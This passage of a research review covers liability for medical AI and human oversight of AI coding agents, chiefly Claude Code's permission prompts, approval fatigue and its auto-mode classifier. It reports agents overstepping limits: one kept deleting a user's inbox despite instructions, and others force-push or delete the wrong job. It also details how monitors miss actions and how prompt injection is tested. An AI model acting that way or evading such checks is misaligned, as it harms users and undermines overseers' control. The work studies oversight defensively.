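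The European Union has already passed a new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product and makes it easier to bring claims against manufacturers. Member states had until December 2026 to adopt it, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). Htin says courts must also presume a causal link if the system's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one. The directive removes two of the obstacles that Lawton and colleagues identified in English law, though they say the United Kingdom may need a similar reform.

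Lawton and colleagues also discuss Smith and Fotheringham's proposal that clinicians and developers share the risk through insurance. Insurance could compensate patients without a long dispute over fault, but the premiums would need to depend on safety, or a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one. Anderson says Utah is considering shared liability. Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has taken out malpractice insurance.

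Changing the software might also reduce the problem. The system could predict the patient's blood test results and heart attack risk under each treatment instead of recommending insulin, and the clinician and patient could discuss these predictions. Lawton and colleagues think clinicians would be more willing to accept liability for a decision they understood and had made themselves. That is reasonable, but a wrong prediction can mislead a clinician just as a wrong recommendation can, so somebody would still have to answer for it.

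Courts may clarify the developer's share of liability before the clinician's. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes *Winters v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit that applies product liability and negligence law to a chatbot. A court has consolidated it with other ChatGPT cases in San Francisco, a procedural step that does not decide who is liable. Because Winters is suing the developer rather than a healthcare provider, even a ruling against OpenAI might not settle how to divide fault when a clinician has approved the AI's advice.

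## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Coding agents write software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer, and many ask permission before doing either. The person who answers is usually the one who set the task, and they don't have to answer within seconds. Yet Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request, and 86% approved it. Much of the public data on permission prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where a second AI model now makes most permission decisions by default.

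### What the user sees

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read files and run a fixed set of harmless commands without asking. It asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run other commands or use the network. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the prompt shows a short description, "Run the test suite", above the command, `npm test`. The user can refuse the command, approve it, approve it along with all later commands that begin the same way, or approve it and switch to automatic checking. The last two options also reduce the number of future prompts.

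The program around the language model enforces permission prompts, which makes them more dependable than an instruction to the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway, and did not stop when told to.

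Like the name of the "cleanup" script, the name `npm test` does not reveal what the command does, because it runs whatever commands the project's settings file lists under "test". A prompt also does not show whether another copy of a file exists or whether colleagues depend on a server. The agent writes the description, so if it has misunderstood the command, the description will probably contain the same mistake.

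Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A permission prompt for that command would have looked like what the user had asked for. To catch the mistake, the user would have had to look up their own job's identifier and compare it with the one in the command.

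When a user chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same project. The rule matches the text of a command, not its effects. If somebody later changes the project's test settings, the approved text will run different commands without a prompt.

### Why a 93% approval rate proves little

In the same article, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users were clicking by reflex.

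Such a rate is compatible with anything from perfect care to none. Let $b$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $c$ the share of harmful requests the user refuses, and $f$ the share of harmless ones the user refuses. The approval rate is then

$$b(1-c) + (1-b)(1-f)$$

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and a person who never looks approves 100%. Users also refuse harmless requests, perhaps because they want a different approach. If they refuse 3% of harmless requests, the approval rate is 96.9% for someone who catches every harmful request and 97.0% for someone who catches none. The approval rate therefore depends almost entirely on the share of harmless requests refused ($f$) and barely changes with the share of harmful requests caught ($c$), which is what safety depends on.

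Nobody has published a reliable value for $b$, but it is probably small. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of agent actions through its public API are irreversible, and users presumably wanted most of those. Most refusals are therefore probably for reasons other than danger.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may well read plans more carefully, but some of this difference would exist even if they read both with equal care. A plan contains many choices that a user can reasonably dislike, whereas running a test is seldom controversial.

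People's efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule allowing certain commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Some of those users may have been working on an isolated machine where little could go wrong. Still, the approval rate covers only the prompts people still receive, so it may largely exclude the users who are most tired of them.

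### Planting a dangerous command

To measure $c$, somebody has to know which requests are harmful. In Anthropic's test, the testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, its automatic check. The published totals give this breakdown:

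| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have caught only slightly more, 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. A second reviewer adds little when both miss the same things, as with the officers who checked targets against the same database.

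The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts, most of which are presumably harmless. The two groups differ, but the similar rates suggest that late in a session the testers may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from routine ones. The testers' refusal rate for harmless requests would settle this, but Anthropic does not report it.

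The test may understate how well people review commands. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and someone paid to finish a session has a reason to keep approving prompts. A developer with a production database on the same machine might read more carefully. But the test may also have been easier than real work, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and an agent's real mistakes usually look like sensible next steps. Anthropic also benefits commercially if customers accept longer runs with fewer interruptions, which is a reason to want an outside team to repeat the test. Still, these biases would have to be very large to close a gap between 14% and 89%.

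People did better in Yan's experiment, which used everyday tasks instead of programming. Participants with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required. The 34 people who had to approve every action refused 60% of those seven. They approved a call to the airport 88% of the time, but approved reading the user's private messages only 35% of the time. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Participants also had reason to expect overreach, since it made up more than a third of the actions. Eighteen prompts are too few to show the decline found in long coding sessions.

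Yan's other results suggest that approval fatigue is only part of the problem, because another group received fewer prompts and was no more careful. These participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then received about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the overreach actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action by hand. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that the system had already filtered out the bad requests. The comparison is imperfect, because Yan assigned later recruits only to the group with rules, and participants in that group saw only the actions their own rules sent to them.

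### How auto mode checks an action

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). It is mainly meant to stop what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, in which an agent trying to help goes further than the user would approve. It can also block honest mistakes and actions caused by prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file.

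The original design sorts actions into three tiers. The first contains tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and commands the user has specifically allowed. Claude Code ignores very broad permissions here, such as one to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. The second tier contains edits to files inside the project, which run without a check because the user can review and undo them through version control, the system that records changes to code. The third tier contains everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, and a language model acting as a classifier checks these actions.

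The classifier works in two stages. It first decides quickly whether to allow or block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it considers the same information again, reasoning step by step before it decides. The second stage removes most false alarms but also allows some actions that the first stage had rightly stopped.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
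|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions let through (52 real ones) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data let through (1,000 artificial ones) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is based on only 52 real overeager actions, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains no harmful actions that everybody overlooked, because Anthropic collected it from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

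The very low false-alarm rate still produces many false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful. The full system would block about 83 of those and 400 harmless ones, so only 17% of its blocks would be correct. With the first stage alone, about 1% would be correct. A person who had to review all these blocks would soon expect them to be wrong.

When auto mode blocks an action, it sends the reason to the agent instead of the user, with an instruction to look for a safer method and not try to get around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one more attempt by the agent and takes none of the user's attention. This is an advantage over target cueing, where false alarms take up the operator's time.

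The classifier also gets less information than the user does. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool output, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's actions. This keeps the agent from persuading the classifier that a bad action is safe, and keeps malicious text in files and web pages from reaching the classifier. The classifier did worse on the overeager actions when Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool output. Human reviewers still see the agent's description directly above the command. Researchers could usefully test whether reviewers catch more harmful commands without it.

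### Mistaking earlier consent for permission

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had already agreed to. For example, a user tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tries to force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history. The user did not agree to that risk. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the new one.

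Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried made the classifier worse overall. The problem is hard partly because people rarely spell out the limits of a request. If someone asks an agent to fix a failed deployment, they may or may not expect it to restart a shared server. Stating the limits in advance seems the most direct remedy, and *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that explicit limits help. But users would have to anticipate what the agent might try, and much of the benefit of an agent is that they don't have to plan every step.

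A user reviewing an action can make the same mistake, but unlike the classifier, they know what they meant. A user who reads and understands "force-push" can tell at once whether they intended it. So a prompt may still be valuable for the few actions where the main uncertainty is about what the user wants.

Wu, Yang and colleagues found in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that people make much better decisions when they understand what a task needs. In the study, 205 people trained an imaginary personal assistant. They chose which data the assistant would need for certain requests and what it could share with other services. A quarter of the permission questions included data the task did not need, and every question came with a warning that this might happen.

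Participants shared the extra data 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and still shared it 37.5% of the time when they recognised that it was not. The scenarios were hypothetical and concerned personal data instead of code, and people might have been more cautious with real data.

Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicts a user's permission decisions from their earlier choices and those of similar users. Its predictions matched users' own decisions 85.1% of the time. Such a model could save people many routine questions, but where users overshare because they misunderstand the task, a model that imitates them well would overshare too.

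### Newer results and the careful reviewer

The 17% miss rate is for the version of auto mode that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's documentation now lists Sonnet 5 as the default classifier, and interactive terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode. Anthropic has not published a new result for the 52 real actions, but it has published several others.

The AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier. Across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In another test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Nearly all of that protection came from the models themselves, since the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%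 even with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is consistent with the test with planted commands, but it is weaker evidence because people chose which mode to use and probably used the two modes for different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

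Whether auto mode is an improvement depends on what it replaces. For someone who had switched off permission prompts, it blocks most harmful actions where previously nothing did. It is probably also a large improvement for someone who approved almost everything. Anthropic conceded at the launch that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action carefully, and the company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

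That careful reviewer may be rare. To beat the March version on overeager actions, a person would have to catch more than 83% of them. Expert radiologists caught 70% of the cancers that researchers inserted into their ordinary work, although reading mammograms is very different from reviewing shell commands. A developer who knows the system well and checks only a few unusual commands might exceed 83%, but it is much less plausible that anyone does so across hundreds of prompts a day.

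### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Before auto mode existed, Anthropic studied how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar range, the share of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

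Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee their agents, but by watching and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. In the terms used for weapons, they have moved from approving actions to vetoing them. This is a reasonable way to supervise work that is easy to undo, but a poor way to prevent the deletion of a database, because the user may notice only after the command has run.

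Anthropic had Claude infer the reasons for a sample of 500,000 user interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the published categories do not separate those cases, so the results do not show that users were catching dangerous actions.

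The rise from 5% to 9% could also have simpler causes. Experienced users may assign longer tasks, which leave more time for an interruption in each turn. Users who reached 750 sessions also probably differed from others at the start. The data covers people who joined after 19 September 2025, so reaching that total by mid-February took an average of about five sessions a day. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical account of the same data, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

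Human involvement also fell as tasks became harder. On Anthropic's public interface, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Approving every step of a long task is impractical, but as a result people give the least supervision to the work they would find hardest to check afterwards.

### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

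In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, so is less able to step in when the machine fails. Patriot crews had this problem when an alarm ended hours of quiet. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents and summarises its position as "oversight degrades the overseer".

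They argue that agents produce more plans, commands and code than people can follow, so users take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. In their account, users who do less of the work themselves gradually lose the skills needed to check it, and beginners may never acquire them. Companies may then treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train agents to produce work that is easy to approve, which would make careless approval even more common.

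There is good evidence of poor attention. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% is what Mitchell and colleagues would predict, but it happened within a single session, which is too short a time to lose the ability to recognise a dangerous command. The testers had probably grown tired or stopped expecting danger, and a break might have restored much of their performance. Lost skill would take longer to restore and would need practice more than rest.

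There is also reasonable evidence that reviewers need skill in the underlying work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect. The defective code passed the available checks, but the researchers warned participants in the instructions that these covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

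Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had fixed the defect. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time was spent making the repair rather than checking more carefully.

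*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) similarly concludes that people at all levels of experience know AI-written code can have problems, but that their ability to find and correct those problems depends strongly on experience. A general warning to check the agent's work is therefore likely to help experts more than beginners.

The evidence that using agents destroys existing skill is much weaker. *Agents That Teach* (2026) cites a controlled study in which developers who used AI scored 17% lower on a later comprehension test than those who did the same tasks without it. Those who delegated everything did worst. This shows that people learn less from work they hand over, but not that an experienced programmer forgets how to read code. Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model, which are even less direct evidence of whether someone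 can catch an agent's mistake.

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who often delegated work to agents did no better or worse than those who did so less often. This gives no sign that regular use quickly ruins people's judgement, or that practice at supervising agents makes people good at it. But with 36 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and heavy users may have been better programmers to begin with, which could have hidden a decline in their judgement.

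Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Some of this improvement may come from familiarity with the tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that overseeing an agent only makes people worse. The benefit of a single warning may fade quickly, though. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, and 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between.

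Any loss of skill probably comes from people no longer writing and debugging code themselves, whether or not they supervise the agent that does it. The claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is therefore also slightly wrong about the cause. Someone who studies an agent's code closely enough to find its defects is still practising. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to follow experienced developers for a year or more and measure how many planted errors they caught at the start and end. They would also need a comparison group that kept doing part of its work without AI.

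Mitchell and colleagues recommend many remedies, including regular work without AI, enforced breaks and asking users to record their own view before seeing the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors, as researchers did with mammograms. Anthropic's test shows this is practical with permission prompts. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

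Auto mode may create a version of Bainbridge's irony. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. By then the user may not have looked at a command for hours, and the agent is probably doing something unusual. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Because these prompts are rare, users might read them more carefully, or they might approve them quickly to get the agent working again. Anthropic has not published how often users refuse these prompts.

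## How many decisions one reviewer can check

In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people refused fewer dangerous requests the longer a session went on. If that is typical, each request takes up the reviewer's time and also leaves them less able to judge the next one. Someone then has to choose which actions a person should review. The research supports sending fewer requests, provided that the machine choosing them is reasonably good at recognising danger.

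### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a human reviewer working with a guard, software that gives each action a coding agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run immediately. The rest go to the reviewer, whose reliability is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(r_{\min},\; 1 - s \cdot \max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, $C$ is the number they can handle before tiring, $s$ is the reliability they lose with each request after that, and $r_{\min}$ is their lowest possible reliability. Turan sets $s$ to 0.02 and $r_{\min}$ to 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, half of those around the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onward.

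A dangerous action can run because the guard did not send it for review or because a tired reviewer approved it. If the guard sends more requests, it misses fewer dangerous actions, but the reviewer misses more. Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled actions, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. A language model scored the actions that simple rules could not settle.

| Requests before the reviewer tires ($C$) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if the guard sends everything |
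|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a reviewer who never tired, this guard's best policy was to send almost every action for review. This is because Turan counts running a forbidden action as 50 times as bad as a needless request, and the guard could catch every forbidden action only by also sending nearly every safe one. Once the reviewer tires, sending every action is worse than sending about two thirds of them.

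The 64% figure is a poor target because it depends on an unusual set of actions. Turan chose mostly hard cases and labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous, so the guard could not send just a few to the reviewer without letting dangerous ones through. For 52 of those 83, the label meant only that a person should decide, and a careful person might well approve the action. The labels are also one person's judgement. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance), the three sets of labels agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model labelled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious one.

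In this model, an extra request makes the reviewer less reliable only on the requests after it, so any harm comes from their order. If the reviewer could check the whole queue from most to least dangerous, sending more requests would never reduce the number caught, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five. This suggests an easy improvement for lists that exist in advance, such as a day's mammograms, although Turan does not test it. An agent's requests can't be sorted this way because they arrive one at a time while it works.

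### Whether real reviewers tire like this

Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve is an assumption and proposes studying real reviewers next. The curve falls with every request beyond capacity, so the main result follows largely from that assumption. Evidence from real people supports some decline but doesn't match this curve very well.

One problem is that Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session. People may also need time to warm up. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), whose work Turan builds on, model this in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* with an accuracy curve that rises and then falls. In one example, accuracy climbs from 80% to 95% and later sinks towards 50%. A reviewer like that could do worse with too few requests as well as with too many. These reviewers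 are simulated too, although Zhang and colleagues base the curve's shape on psychological research.

Fatigue can also lead reviewers to raise more false alarms, rather than approve too much as Turan's reviewer does. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. The share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Time of day may also matter, so the drop does not isolate the effect of workload.

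*The vigilance decrement*, a 2025 review of research on sustained attention, describes a possible explanation for such differences. The psychologist Michael Posner suggested that the pace of events matters. When events come quickly, people get worse at telling signals from harmless events. When events come slowly, people can still tell them apart but become more reluctant to report a signal. The data support this only loosely. If he is right, a reviewer facing a rapid stream of prompts needs fewer of them, while a reviewer who sees one an hour may need reminding that some are dangerous.

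### The 1985 analysis of alarms and human monitors

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied a similar arrangement in automated factories, airliner cockpits and power plants. An automatic alarm monitors the process, and when it sounds, a person examines the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. Designers usually set the threshold that gives the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that a different threshold is best for the alarm and the person together, and that designers could gain a great deal by accounting for the person's workload. Their argument could therefore apply to a rested but overloaded reviewer as well as to a tired one.

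The analysis uses signal detection theory, which separates how well a detector can tell targets from harmless events from how readily it reports one. The measure of the former is sensitivity:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A detector that flags targets and harmless events equally often has a $d'$ of zero. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, write the sensitivity of the pair as

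$$d'_{\mathrm{eff}} = F(d'_A,\ d'_H,\ c_A,\ c_H,\ r_{AH})$$

$F$ stands for a function of five quantities. $d'_A$ and $d'_H$ are the sensitivities of the automatic aid and the human, $c_A$ and $c_H$ are their thresholds, and $r_{AH}$ is the correlation between the information each of them has. If that correlation is zero and both thresholds are ideal, the best the pair can do is approximately

$$d'_{\mathrm{eff}} \approx \sqrt{d_H'^2 + d_A'^2 - 0.3\,d'_H d'_A}$$

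A person adds most when they are about as good as the machine at detecting targets, and very little when they are much worse. If each has a sensitivity of 1 and the false-alarm rate is 5%, either would catch 26% of targets alone, and together they could catch about 37%. If the machine's sensitivity is 2 and the person's is still 1, the machine alone catches 64% and the pair at most 66%.

A person working with an aid usually falls short of these limits. Meyer and Kuchar's review of experiments found that people give good aids too little weight and useless ones too much, so the person or the aid alone, whichever is better, can outperform the two together. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* starts from the finding that people use decision aids inefficiently and tests it with an aid that was right 93% of the time.

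Shared information reduces the benefit further. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, an experiment with people and an automatic alarm, the person and alarm together became less sensitive as their information overlapped more, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. A user who sees only the command and the agent's description of it probably has much the same information as the guard, which has read the same command.

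Wickens and Colcombe take the 1985 analysis to mean that a person with an alarm system may do better than the person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. Pilots in their own experiment did better with more false alarms, but real conflicts were common there. Harmful agent actions are probably much rarer, so the 1985 warning is more relevant to them.

### Sending 50 actions instead of 1,000

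In this invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions in a day, and 10 of them are harmful. If the guard sends all 1,000 to a reviewer, the tired reviewer catches 30% of the harmful ones, which is 3. If the guard sends only the 50 it scores as riskiest, and 8 of those are harmful, an alert reviewer catches 85% of the 8, or about 7. Two harmful actions run without review, but the total number of harmful actions that run falls from 7 to about 3.

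The catch rates are invented, but Turan's formula gives similar rates. If the harmful actions are spread evenly through the queue, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch about 24% of them over 1,000 requests and 87% over 50.

The advantage depends on how many harmful actions the guard ranks in the top 50. The next table varies only that number and keeps the reviewer's catch rates the same.

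| Actions sent | Harmful ones among them | Caught | Never reviewed | Harmful actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10 | 3.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Top 50, good ranking | 8 | 6.8 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Top 50, fair ranking | 6 | 5.1 | 4 | 4.9 |
| Top 50, weak ranking | 4 | 3.4 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Top 50, poor ranking | 2 | 1.7 | 8 | 8.3 |
| 50 at random | 0.5 | 0.4 | 9.5 | 9.6 |

In general, let $H$ be the number of harmful actions and $k$ the number of them that the guard sends. Let $q_{\text{all}}$ be the share the reviewer catches when everything is sent, and $q_{\text{few}}$ the share they catch in the shorter queue. Sending fewer is better if

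$$k > H \times \frac{q_{\text{all}}}{q_{\text{few}}}$$

Here that is 10 × 0.30 / 0.85, or 3.5, so the guard has to place at least 4 of the 10 harmful actions in the top 50. If the reviewer still caught 60% of the harmful actions in the long queue, the guard would have to place at least 8. The ranking must therefore be better to justify hiding actions from a reviewer who tires less.

Even a tireless reviewer should behave differently with the shorter queue, because harm is no longer so rare in it. Let $\beta^*$ be how many times likelier the evidence must be for a harmful action than for a harmless one before refusing is the right choice. In Meyer and Kuchar's analysis, for a flagged action,

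$$\beta^* = U \times \frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{f}{h}$$

where $b$ is the base rate, $f$ the share of harmless actions the guard flags, $h$ the share of harmful ones it flags, and $U$ the cost of a needless refusal divided by the cost of approving something harmful. If approving something harmful is 50 times as bad, $\beta^*$ is about 2 when the guard sends everything, because flagging every action tells the reviewer nothing. It falls to about 0.1 for the top 50. With the longer queue the reviewer needs some positive sign of harm to refuse, but with the shorter one they should refuse unless the action looks clearly safe. People generally adjust too little to such changes, so they would probably get only part of this benefit.

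A weak ranking would also hurt more than the table suggests, because if only 2 of the 50 requests are harmful, the reviewer gets used to approving and the 85% figure becomes hard to believe.

With catch rates like those in Anthropic's test, choosing the right 50 actions to review would help but would not be enough. If reviewers catch 17% of harmful actions when fresh and 5% later, they would stop about 1.4 in the short queue and 0.5 in the long one. Blocking all 50 automatically would stop 8 harmful actions, but the agent would have to do the other 42, which are harmless, another way. When reviewers miss this many harmful actions, a person is probably more useful for releasing harmless actions that the system has blocked than for stopping harmful ones.

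There is little evidence on how ranking alerts affects the people who receive them. *Dealing with information overload*, a 2023 review, describes a program that ranks computer-security alerts by urgency, but its developers tested only the algorithm, not whether staff coped better. In one clinical trial of a different system, nurses responded three times faster to the alarms that mattered, with no harm to their other work.

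### Reviewing plans and irreversible steps

Companies and regulators have started to move away from having a person approve every action. Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to define checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. OpenAI designed Operator, its web-browsing agent, to ask before actions with real-world consequences, to require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and to decline some high-risk tasks. These policies show current practice, but they are not evidence that the checkpoints catch harmful actions.

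Pausing only before irreversible steps would reduce the load. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agent actions through its public interface are irreversible, which would mean eight requests per 1,000 actions. Even the most easily tired reviewer in Turan's model could handle that. But a person or software must first recognise which steps are irreversible, and a mistake there has the same effect as a bad ranking. Deleting a file is reversible only if there is a backup. Sending a message can look routine, but nobody can undo it once the recipient has read it. Google Cloud has called for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them together. If they worked, fewer steps would need a pause, though people would still have to notice the damage in time.

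Reviewing a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one, made while the user is still thinking about the task. Users reject plans far more often than single actions, but Anthropic's figures don't measure how many of the rejected plans were dangerous. A plan can also be too vague to reveal the harm. For example, "Remove the old backups" may be a sensible step, but whether it is safe depends on which backups the agent counts as old. Plan review is therefore better for catching a misunderstood goal than a badly chosen command. It works best with a pause before the few irreversible steps.

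### Sampling afterwards and planting test cases

An organisation that sends reviewers only the riskiest actions needs a way to find out what it is missing. Someone can examine a random sample of the other actions later, without rushing, because no agent is waiting. This cannot prevent harm from those actions, but it can reveal that the guard is ranking actions poorly.

A small sample can easily miss harmful actions when they are rare. In the invented example, the guard lets 950 actions run unreviewed, and two of them are harmful. A random sample of 100 has only about a one in five chance of including at least one of them. If the sample contains none, the true share could still plausibly be as high as 3%, or 28 of the 950. An organisation would have to combine results over weeks or sample more heavily just below the threshold. It would also have to decide what counts as harmful, and Turan's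 three roles often disagreed about that.

Several frameworks recommend relaxing approval rules for agents that have proved reliable. Sampling matters especially where organisations do this, since an agent can have a clean record either because it made no mistakes or because nobody checked the actions it took without asking for approval.

Planted test cases measure the reviewer's performance instead of the guard's, and they are the best supported of the alternatives discussed here. Researchers have used them with radiologists and with users of coding agents, and both groups detected far fewer than an organisation might have assumed. But in a 1989 air traffic control experiment summarised in the FAA's *Office of Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports*, when a computer aid occasionally failed to help with a problem, people detected the problem no less efficiently than they did without the aid.

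The tests have to be about as hard as the real cases. Mou and colleagues studied people who had labelled thousands of small images for a research dataset, and found nine who passed the official attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Some of these drops may be due to chance, because the nine were picked from a large group, but the example shows how an easy test can miss a real decline. Planted commands that are too obvious could also miss one.

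The smaller the difference to be detected, the more tests are needed. Twenty would usually be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 85% of harmful actions from one who catches 30%. Detecting a fall from 85% to 75% would take about 250 tests before the fall and 250 after it, which is more than most reviewers could take without noticing that they were being tested. For smaller differences, an organisation would have to pool results from a team.

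### Capping a reviewer's load

Time is the simplest limit on how many decisions one reviewer can check. In six hours, a reviewer who spent 7.9 seconds on each decision, as the aviators did in the 1994 simulation, could check about 2,700. At two minutes each, roughly the pace of the radiologists in the laboratory, the reviewer could check 180. At 10.8 minutes each, the average for programmers who found and fixed a hidden defect, the total falls to 33. These are upper limits because they ignore fatigue, though the last one includes time spent on repairs. The figures suggest that no single cap could suit every kind of request, and that a cap on commands per day would mean little without a minimum time for each.

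The evidence that caps improve detection is indirect. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton presented alarms every one, four or eight seconds. The pace affected how well people detected the important alarms, but the share of alarms that were important, which went up to 10%, did not. This result supports limiting the pace more than limiting the daily total. It also seems to conflict with the evidence that people miss targets more often when they are rare, though a range that stops at 10% may have been too narrow to show that effect.

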